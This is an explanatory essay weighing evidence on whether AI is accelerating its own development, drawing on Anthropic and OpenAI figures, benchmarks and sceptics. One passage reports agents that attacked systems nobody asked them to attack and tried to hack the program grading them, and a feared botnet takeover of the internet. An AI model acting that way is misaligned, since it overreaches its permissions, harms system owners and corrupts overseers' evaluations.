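# AI progress in mathematics, science, law and medicine, and whether it speeds itself up

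## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including unreleased ones. They write software, prove theorems, answer medical questions and draft legal documents. Many people who build or study them think the models' progress has become self-reinforcing, because the models now help build their successors.

This view combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that models are improving at many kinds of professional work. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes rapid improvement in every domain AISI tested, though AISI chose those domains for their relevance to national security and public safety. The second claim is about what causes the improvement. AISI's *Technical primer*, from November 2026,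 describes a potential feedback loop in which more capable AI does more research, and that research produces more capable AI.

Either claim could hold without the other. Models might get better at law only because laboratories buy more chips and data, or they might become excellent at AI research and stay mediocre elsewhere. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about whether skill at AI research would carry over to other fields. Some found it self-evident that it would, while others expected each field to need its own costly data.

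### From Good's machine to recursive self-improvement

The idea of self-reinforcing progress goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he imagined people putting a good enough machine to work on designing a better one, at which point an "explosion" would occur. His better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that such a machine would arrive within the twentieth century, a forecast that Vernor Vinge later quoted in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

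Good's premises imply only that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one. His conclusion, an intelligence explosion, also requires designers to get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find. The definition of ultraintelligence does not guarantee this. Good's threshold was also very high, and the present dispute is about models that fall short of it and do only part of the design work.

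The modern name took shape around 2001, when *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) listed "recursive self-enhancement" among the reasons AI might pass far beyond the human level. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) credits Yudkowsky with popularising the form that lasted, "recursive self-improvement" (RSI). Yampolskiy (2015) then tried to make the term precise in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the resulting scheme, in which software may modify itself without getting better, get better within a fixed method with diminishing returns, or improve its own capacity to improve. Only the last is strong RSI, and according to the same paper, no deployed system is known to have convincingly achieved it.

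*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as a process that can involve many AI agents, human staff, automated tests and data centres together. The word "self" is misleading because it suggests one program rewriting its own code. The process is recursive because the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for further gains.

Companies disagree on how much of that process must be automatic. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some use the term whenever AI contributes to improving models, and others only when AI does the whole job by itself. In the strict sense, recursive self-improvement (RSI) means that AI designs and builds its own successor without human help. This sense is more useful, because in the loose sense RSI began years ago, when researchers first used one generation of models to write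 code for the next.

### Four grades of the claim

Claims about AI's role in its own progress come in four grades: assistance (AI helps to build models), acceleration (its help makes progress faster), compounding (the faster progress speeds up later progress) and full autonomy (AI builds its successor with no human help). People often offer evidence for one of these claims as if it established another.

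Records of AI use are enough to show that AI assists research. Toner and colleagues found that frontier companies were already using their own best models in research, and cite an employee who used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand new training environments. Such records can also show how much responsibility AI takes. For *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and web search, nine developers rated AI's autonomy in 11 kinds of task on a five-level scale. Only one of the 99 ratings reached the top level, at which AI also chooses the research objectives. The ratings don't measure productivity, so they can't show whether AI sped up the model's development.

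Acceleration is harder to show because it requires comparing a laboratory's progress with an estimate of what the same staff and chips would have achieved without AI. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the evaluation nonprofit METR judged in November 2026 that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI. Researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises one person's effective output, differs from overall speed-up, the factor by which it raises the pace of the laboratory's total progress. For example, if coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the project still needs 55% of its former time, so it runs about 1.8 times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, because the parts that haven't been sped up come to take up most of the remaining time and limit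 the overall gain.

Progress compounds only if the better models that come out of faster research raise the pace again, so a single rise in pace, however large, does not show compounding. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this loop. Present capability raises research productivity, only a fraction of that potential gain survives the development process, and what survives produces a more capable successor after a delay. Meanwhile, the next improvement may be harder to find. If each unit of improvement leads to half a unit more in the next cycle, the extra gains are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, and their total never exceeds one unit. If each unit leads to more than one, each gain is larger than the last. Evidence of compounding would be a series of speed-ups, each traceable to the model before it, after allowing for growth in staff and compute (the computing power that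 laboratories use for training and experiments). The extreme form of compounding is Good's explosion, which GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* defines as years of AI progress compressed into months or less.

Under full autonomy, AI would choose the goals, design the successor, train it and approve it, and the development record would contain no human decisions. The successor must also be better. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) treats autonomy and improvement as separate requirements, and for improvement it requires gains under controlled resources and assessment. According to AISI, people still set research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue in late November 2026.

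A laboratory need not pass through the grades in order. Progress could compound while people remain in charge of every project. Full autonomy could also arrive without leading to much further progress. Toner and colleagues call this case a "fizzle", in which AI does more and more of the research but the discoveries are too small to drive further gains.

The question of who decides whether a change is an improvement applies to all four. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), Chen, Wang and Qu surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all of them study bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside test. Open-ended self-improvement, in which the system also revises the test, is rare. So a paper with "self-improving" in its title is usually evidence of something much narrower than what Good had in mind.

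### How a laboratory makes a model

Training a language model begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text. The training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors. A glossary from Harvard's Belfer Center describes a later step, instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of tasks with correct responses.

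Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for results. In the version Salvaggio describes, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the kind of text that led to right answers more likely. Salvaggio attributes much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics to this method. The method also helps explain why progress can be uneven, because a program can check whether code runs far more easily than whether a legal strategy is wise.

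Before and between large training runs, researchers test changes on a smaller scale, such as a new mixture of data or a different training rule, and keep what works. They then evaluate the trained model to find out what it can do and whether it is safe to release.

AI can contribute at every stage. Models already filter training data, grade answers and write the code for experiments. Toner and colleagues divide the human work into engineering tasks, such as implementing experiments and finding bugs, and scientific tasks, such as forming hypotheses and deciding which ideas should get compute. At the time of their workshop, AI seemed to help most with engineering. Faster coding does not reduce the need for some inputs, such as the thousand chips an experiment might use for a week.

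Laboratories often use a new model in their own research before releasing it to the public. Outsiders who test only released models therefore learn late what the most capable models can do, and they can mistake a change in release habits for a change in progress. If a company held its best model back for six extra months, a chart by release date would show a slowdown even if research had not slowed. Toner and colleagues propose tracking the gap between internal and released models for this reason.

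### Kinds of evidence

Most of the numbers in this debate come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They let anyone with access compare models under the same conditions. They can also give early warning, because models become capable of work before people adopt them for it. Their weakness is that designers prefer tasks that are self-contained and easy to score, and much professional work is neither. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) rated their longer software and research tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as a novel situation or a need to coordinate in real time. The tasks averaged 3.2, while they estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Models' success rate fell by roughly eight percentage points with each extra point, although models improved over time about as much on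 the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones.

A benchmark can also become saturated, meaning that models score so near the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. After that, flat scores don't show whether models are still improving.

Experts can grade work that no program can score. In a 2026 study that Salvaggio describes, AI agents tackled research questions from papers not yet published, and the researchers who wrote those papers graded the results. Expert graders can catch an argument that is fluent but wrong. However, expert grading is slow and expensive, so samples tend to be small, and graders may disagree or favour their own approach.

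A randomised trial decides by chance which people or tasks get AI, so that other causes even out. It is the best way to learn whether AI changed the outcome. But each trial measures particular people using a particular model, and better models may be out by the time the results are published. No one can run such a trial on the whole question of whether AI speeds up its own progress, because there is no copy of Anthropic working without Claude to use as a comparison.

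Deployment data come from actual use, such as logs, spending and the share of code that AI wrote. They cover the messy work that benchmarks omit, but they lack a comparison group, and companies choose what to disclose. Anthropic states, and Chen and colleagues repeat, that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026. This is good evidence of assistance, but it doesn't show how long people would have taken to write the code, or how much of it they would have written at all.

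### Time horizons and combined indexes

Kwa and colleagues, most of them at METR, wanted a measure that would remain useful after models reached the top scores on any one benchmark, and that would mean something outside it. They define a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes in 50% of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled human needs. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take from about a second to about 30 hours. For most tasks, the length is the typical time of the people who succeeded, drawn from more than 800 timed attempts. Each model tried each task about eight times.

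The results for an imaginary model might look like this:

| Time a skilled person needs | Model's success rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 90% | 90% |
| 30 minutes | 80% | 79% |
| 1 hour | 60% | 61% |
| 2 hours | 40% | 39% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 21% |
| 8 hours | 10% | 10% |

The last column comes from a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% to near zero. For a task of length *t*, the curve gives a success rate of 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where β sets how steeply success falls and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the success rate is exactly one half. The best fit here has β at about 1.3 and *h* at about 85 minutes, although no task in the set is exactly that long. The same curve crosses 80% at about 29 minutes, so the horizon is much shorter for anyone who needs a dependable assistant. In practice, the gap can be proportionally wider. Claude 3.7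 Sonnet, a frontier model of early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15.

A horizon of 85 minutes measures how long the tasks take humans, not how long the model works, and it depends on which humans are timed. On a small set of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, so the same model would have a far longer horizon if measured against the contractors. The method also needs tasks that the model fails. Once a model completes nearly everything in the set, the 50% point lies beyond the data and can only be guessed by extending the curve.

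The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score. It uses a related statistical idea, but estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty together from the scores alone, without human task times. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark and 10% on a hard one, while model B scores 90% and 50%. If success falls off equally steeply on both benchmarks, a logistic curve fits all four scores when B is 2.2 units above A and the hard benchmark is 2.2 units above the easy one. If model C takes only the hard benchmark and scores 90%, it is another 2.2 units above B. On the easy benchmark, C would score about 99%, only nine points more than B, even though B's equally large lead over A produced a forty-point gap there.

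Because the benchmarks overlap, the scale can still measure progress after any one of them saturates. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI. The units are arbitrary, so a model with twice the score is not twice as capable in any ordinary sense. Anyone who claims that progress on the index has doubled in pace is assuming that a point at the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down, which the scores alone cannot confirm.

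## The case that AI is already speeding up its own development

People who think the feedback loop has started see most AI progress as a repeated cycle, which the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described in *Automating AI Research* in May 2026. Researchers take a system that works well, give it more data or compute, see what breaks, find an engineering fix and scale it up again. Ideas that change the field, such as the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), are rare. Much of the remaining research consists of variations on known experiments, and AI can choose which ones to run. Clark concedes that AI cannot yet invent radical new ideas, but argues that it may not need to. If AI can do the routine work, each model helps its makers build a better one, which can take over more of the work on the next.

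Clark's evidence comes from public benchmarks. On SWE-bench, in which models fix real bugs in open-source software, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model of spring 2026. On CORE-Bench, in which models rerun the code behind a published paper and check its results, the best score rose from 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. Models did less well on PostTrainBench, in which an agent (a model that can run programs and act on the results) trains a small open model to do better on a given benchmark. The best agents scored 25–28% in April 2026, compared with 51% for versions that human researchers had trained. All three benchmarks give the model a problem that someone else chose. Clark concludes that AI can now automate much of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, but leaves open how much of AI research it can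 do.

Public benchmarks also cannot show whether a laboratory is moving faster, so Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, adds figures from inside the company. Clark wrote it with a colleague, Marina Favaro, and the two essays make the same argument, but the internal figures are new evidence.

### Anthropic's internal figures

By May 2026, Claude was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged (accepted into its shared codebase), up from the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. This figure covers only production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. It is probably an underestimate, because the tracing has gaps and the rest includes code that other programs generated. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

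The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models started working alone for longer. This timing makes AI the likely cause. But Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. The company does not reward staff for writing more lines, but a model may still write more than it needs to.

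Some of the extra code also does work that no one would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but they did not shorten the next model's development by four years.

More code speeds up research only if the code works. To estimate how often it does, Anthropic has a Claude model read records of Claude Code sessions and count a success when the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer does not know what the answer will look like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such task, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the fault to an obscure debugging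 setting and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this work would normally take two to three days.

Anthropic warns that changes in workload can move these rates in the short term. Such changes could also distort the longer trend. Engineers will see more successes with the same model as they learn which problems suit Claude. If they give a better model harder problems, the rates will understate its improvement. The judge is also a Claude model, so it may miss the same mistakes as the agent it grades.

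A fixed test avoids the problem of changing workloads. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small language model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. According to Clark, the average speed-up was 2.9 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, 16.5 times for Opus 4.5 that November, 30 times for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and 52 times for Mythos Preview in April. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. If the original program took an hour to run, the person's version would take 15 minutes and Mythos Preview's about 69 seconds.

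This is strong evidence that models have improved at optimising code towards a fixed goal, but it does not mean that Anthropic trains models 52 times as fast. The company says the multiple depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and recommends comparing the models with one another and with the human result. The human figure is for a single day's work, so it doesn't show how much a specialist could improve the code in a month.

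In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 staff from across its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most of the optional work that inflates the count of merged code. Anthropic still expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, because respondents may not have allowed for biases and METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Respondents also had to imagine their output without AI, since none of them had gone back to working without it.

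The last figure concerns judgement, which Anthropic considers Claude's main remaining weakness. Its staff examined real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers were investigating open-ended problems, and found 129 moments when the researcher went off course. They showed each model only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

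Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the human choice was poor, so those scores do not show that Claude has better judgement than the company's researchers. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments where the human's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Taken at face value, the 64% and 20% figures imply that a model would win most comparisons overall only if researchers chose poorly more than two-thirds of the time. The judge also knew where the human's choice had led, whereas no one had tried the model's. The test does support Anthropic's more modest reading, that models are improving at this kind of decision. But with 129 moments, each score has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

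### OpenAI's account

OpenAI's records also show agents taking on more of the work. In a September 6 post, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. In May, their total was still below the human one. This measures activity, including time agents spend on dead ends. The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown significantly, so the increase may not be due to agents.

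A less obvious sign is that OpenAI's researchers now ask one another for less help. Posts fell in one of the main internal channels where they seek technical support, and one team stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting because so few people came. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. This suggests that AI agents have removed a source of delay, although the company does not estimate how much time they saved.

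Agents did much less of the planning. OpenAI sorted their output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Output grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the total. People also had to intervene at least once to keep agents on track in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

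By October agents needed less help, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's November update. Without anyone stepping in, agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers had also changed what they delegated, so better models may explain only part of the rise. Agents did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

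OpenAI's staff valued the agents highly but did not fully trust them. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Yet interviewees criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas sampled from GPT-6 Astra's development, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped to generate key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If they are right, AI is beginning to contribute ideas as well as labour, which would matter more than any of the activity counts. However, the evidence for this is a few people's recollections of where ideas came from.

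### If people keep choosing the directions

People still decide what to work on and which results to trust, which is arguably the most important part of research. Anthropic argues that progress would speed up even if Claude never acquired good research judgement. People would spend their time setting directions, a "single-digit fraction" of the work, and Claude would do the rest, so each researcher would steer far more work than before. The company says that even this conservative reading implies "compounding acceleration".

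Amdahl's law gives a way to test the reply. Suppose people take as long as ever to choose directions, and AI speeds up everything else. The whole project then runs this many times as fast:

| Share of original time spent choosing directions | Rest is 4 times as fast | Rest is 10 times as fast | Rest is 100 times as fast | Rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |

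The reply is right about acceleration, since automating the rest of a project can make it several times as fast even if choosing directions takes a fifth of the time. But the table doesn't show compounding. In the 5% case, the first tenfold improvement in AI makes the project 6.9 times as fast, the second multiplies that speed by only 2.4, and the third by less than 1.2. Better models would keep helping, but by less each time unless the human part shrinks too.

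It might shrink if, as Anthropic expects, one decision could launch much more work. A researcher who sets a goal for twenty agents spends less time directing each experiment than one who runs every experiment by hand, but the agents also produce more code and results for people to judge. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck, and that its staff now have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue. An automated Claude reviewer helps with some of this review. A retrospective analysis found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot site.

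The size of the human share also matters, and Anthropic gives no measurement to support its "single-digit fraction". OpenAI found that planning makes up little of what agents produce, but this reflects how rarely researchers delegate planning and doesn't measure how long they spend on it themselves.

A laboratory can partly make up for poor judgement by trying more ideas, but compute limits how many it can try. If one in five of a good researcher's ideas works and only one in twenty of an agent's does, the agent needs four times as many experiments for each success. That is practical when an experiment runs for minutes on one chip, but not when it occupies a thousand chips for a week. So automation without good judgement should speed up small-scale research more than large training runs.

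Anthropic also offers a less conservative reading, in which research judgement is another skill that models lack at first and later acquire. In that case, the human share would keep falling and the limits in the table would no longer apply. The evidence for this is thin so far, consisting mainly of the 129 research moments, the report that Codex contributed to GPT-6.2 Astra, and a project in which Claude agents designed their own experiments on a safety problem that people had chosen.

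### What they expect next

Anthropic thinks AI development is probably heading for a period in which AI does most of the work while people set directions and judge results. It considers full recursive self-improvement plausible but not inevitable, and a stall unlikely, because none of the trends it measures has yet flattened. OpenAI's target is to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. Meeting its earlier target, for an automated research intern, shows only that the company could automate well-defined tasks.

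Clark goes further, giving a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 a frontier model will be able to train its own successor without human involvement, and 30% for 2027. He expects a demonstration with a smaller model within a year or two. He doesn't expect the full version sooner because, he says, AI research needs some creativity, which models have not yet shown in a major way. This weakens his earlier argument that routine engineering may be enough, since if it were, the lack of creativity would be a poor reason to expect a delay. If automation has not arrived by the end of 2028, Clark will conclude that the current approach to AI has a fundamental deficiency that people must fix.

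Anthropic's chief executive made the strongest claim about current progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. The figures in Anthropic's June essay stop in May, so they cannot confirm this. METR later judged that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, which supports his claim, but only for one company.

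Amodei's second concern was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that no one had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program grading them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He wants companies to slow the growth of capabilities, without halting training, so that safety work can catch up. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to employees', and called for coordination first among companies in democracies and then between governments worldwide.

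Leading figures at OpenAI had reached a similar view. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as hoping that voluntary slowdowns will become common until laboratories share safety standards. All these people work for companies that gain when investors believe their models are advancing quickly, but a public call to slow down does not obviously serve that interest.

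A slowdown would also have to cover the whole laboratory. In August, OpenAI tightened security around its Astra models after early signs that they might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power it used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers used more computing power on other models, which offset about 85% of the drop.

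## The cases for doubting it

Most people who doubt that AI progress reinforces itself still accept that AI helps to build AI. Some think this help cannot speed up progress for long, because research depends on things AI cannot supply. Others expect new abilities to spread slowly from the laboratory to hospitals, courts and offices. Still others think "self-improvement" is the wrong name for what is happening. These views are compatible, so evidence against one may not count against the others.

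### Bottlenecks in research

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert predicts that models will become central to their own development. But he expects progress to look more linear than exponential, because each cycle loses some of its gains to friction.

Part of the friction is that agents are good at lowering a single number, such as a model's error in predicting text, but a model with a lower error is not always more useful. The best researchers make many changes work together. Lambert thinks over 90% of the difficulty in post-training, the stage after a model's initial training, lies in gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other tasks. He also recalls the excitement during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, about software that would design models automatically, but that software never changed his job.

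Adding more agents also helps less and less. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but only some people can make good use of 30 or 40, and few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert expects models to have the same problem managing other agents, because similar models tend to come up with similar solutions. People also decide who gets the chips, and he doubts that any company would let agents use billions of dollars' worth of chips unsupervised.

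Some research has to be done in sequence. If a training run takes three months and each run builds on the last, a laboratory can complete only four a year, whether it has a hundred researchers or a million agents. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that limits on working in parallel have usually mattered less than a shortage of research inputs. These limits could matter much more if automation made AI labour plentiful.

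New ideas may be getting harder to find. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) cites earlier work by Bloom and colleagues for the point that continued improvement takes more and more human effort as research becomes more difficult. A laboratory might then need much of its extra speed just to keep making discoveries at the old rate.

Progress can be fast despite bottlenecks, however. Toner and colleagues describe an "expanding pie", in which people keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. AI research might then advance very quickly with people still central to it. Amdahl's law describes a different case, in which a fixed set of human tasks limits the overall pace.

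Researchers' opinions on these limits depend partly on where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen people distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty would be telling good ideas from bad ones.

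Sixteen of the 25 people interviewed expressed some technical scepticism about explosive growth, but 20 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so at least 11 expressed both views. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement.

Most researchers at frontier companies saw a fairly clear path to automation through incremental improvements. Academics more often expected obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove. One former frontier company researcher said that people inside the laboratories had watched earlier objections turn out to be false. More sceptical participants replied that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they depend on investors. Academics face the opposite pressure, and one doctoral student said that anyone who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a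 bit of a crackpot". A researcher's workplace affects both what they have seen and what they can comfortably say, and the interviews cannot separate the two.

The sample is also a poor guide to how common each opinion is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 25 (14%) took part. Ten of the 25 came through recommendations and professional contacts, including contacts from an AI safety research programme. All the interviews took place before the models of 2026 existed.

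Supporters reply that faster research will remove the bottlenecks. In one model that Toner and colleagues describe, AI raises productivity by perhaps 20% at first, then tenfold, then a hundredfold, and solves the remaining problems along the way. Epoch AI cites Anthropic's agent teams as a technology that lets one project use more compute at once. A researcher at a frontier company told Field and colleagues that human time will stop being a major constraint once models can evaluate their own answers. Even Lambert accepts that better engineering permanently raises the rate and scale of experiments.

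New evidence may not settle this argument, because each side can explain away results that seem to favour the other. Toner and colleagues give the example of a model that struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress sees a sign of limited intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress blames the software that connects the model to the computer. If AI then automates more research tasks, the person who expects slow progress can say those tasks were unusually easy to specify and check. Either side could make its view easier to test by naming a task that it expects AI to be able, or unable, to do by a certain date.

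### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI is a technology like electricity or the internet. They count both of those as "normal", so the term does not imply that AI's effects will be small. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species, autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

Their forecast depends on the steps between an invention and its effects. Slides by Narayanan, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, set out four stages. Researchers develop a method, such as the language model. Companies build products from it, such as a code editor. Early adopters then find uses for the products, and finally people and institutions adapt to them. A benchmark measures progress only at the first stage. A model might be able to do a task, for example, but fail too often for a business to rely on it.

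Even easy changes can spread slowly. According to O'Reilly, Narayanan cited figures from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, showing that on a given day, fewer than 1% of free users and 7% of paying users were using ChatGPT's stronger models. Paying users already had access to these models, so access alone cannot explain the low figure. But people who ask a chatbot casual questions may have little need for a stronger model, which makes them a poor guide to how quickly a law firm or a hospital would adopt one.

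The wider economy offers better evidence. In May, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) discussed an essay by the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed that AI was affecting work slowly. He noted that economic growth was average, US unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable.

Kapoor and Narayanan also warn against taking companies' demonstrations at face value. They and three colleagues examined Google's announcement that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Google disclosed in its post that the prompt ran to "many thousands of lines", but did not clearly define what counted as human help. It released neither the code nor the logs, so outsiders could not check whether the agents had copied an existing system. Simple operating systems are a common student project, and many are online. The critics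 still accepted the run as further evidence that agents can make progress on some kinds of work for very long periods with little or no help.

Narayanan once said that recursive self-improvement, if it arrived, would also be adopted slowly. He was more guarded in *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a talk at a machine learning conference in July. He said he was not losing sleep over recursive self-improvement, but that the "normal technology" framework holds only until some discontinuity occurs. A post about the talk in AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter he writes with Kapoor, names recursive self-improvement as a possible cause of such a discontinuity.

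Supporters can accept most of this and still expect the feedback loop to run, because AI laboratories are the first places that need to adopt AI. Toner and colleagues point out that laboratory staff know their models' strengths and weaknesses and develop the models with their own research tasks in mind, which are advantages hospitals lack. Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar exception for people who misuse AI, since an attacker can do harm without waiting for an organisation to change how it works.

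Slow adoption is a stronger argument against rapid change across the economy than against rapid progress inside a few companies. How soon progress inside those companies would change the wider economy depends partly on whether models need separate data for each field, as some experts at the July 2025 workshop expected. If models could learn a new job from a few examples, the delay would be shorter, though fields that rely on physical trial and error would still need time for experiments.

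### What is the "self"?

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement refers to. Every improvement process needs a signal of what counts as better, and something has to change that signal when it stops being useful. Tests can provide the signal for code, but Salvaggio argues that models cannot yet generate equally good signals for every part of their own development. Many agents are also copies of one model, so their ideas tend to converge. Salvaggio compares the result to the howl of a microphone too close to its speaker, and cites a study in which agents kept following approaches that had failed.

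Such failures matter most when no one is there to correct them. An agent that repeats its mistakes cannot take over a laboratory, but it may still save a researcher weeks of work. So Salvaggio's argument is stronger against full autonomy than against acceleration.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind today's AI, doubts that language models are the right starting point. He said in an April 2026 lecture that they "fool us into thinking they are smart" because they manipulate language, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). At a later conference he called them essentially useless for real-world signals such as video from industrial sensors, French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports. LeCun has a commercial interest in this view. His company, AMI Labs, is developing a rival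 approach based on "world models", according to the page for a podcast interview, *EP20* (2025).

Even if LeCun is right about sensors, progress may not stall, because most AI research consists of code, text and numbers, which suit language models far better than video does. His objection would matter more if the next major advance required an idea that these models could not find. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that past attempts to have AI improve AI had brought minor gains but no big creative leaps.

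Other critics focus on who benefits from the story, though they disagree about whether AI companies gain from their own warnings. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion, when METR published its estimate of the company's acceleration. Anthropic had commissioned the report and redacted the evidence that METR found most useful. The machine learning pioneer Michael I. Jordan, interviewed in Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, calls the companies' appeals for regulation "theater" and predicts that, once listed on the stock market, they will excuse missed targets by claiming to be saving humanity. LeCun, by contrast, told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that warning people AI could kill them was the worst marketing imaginable.

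In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Heusser (2026) accuses AI companies of equivocating about that term. He argues that the public pictures a machine that makes itself ever more intelligent, while the industry means AI that gathers data and runs the training of the next model. The charge does not fit Anthropic, which uses the strict definition and says it has not reached that point.

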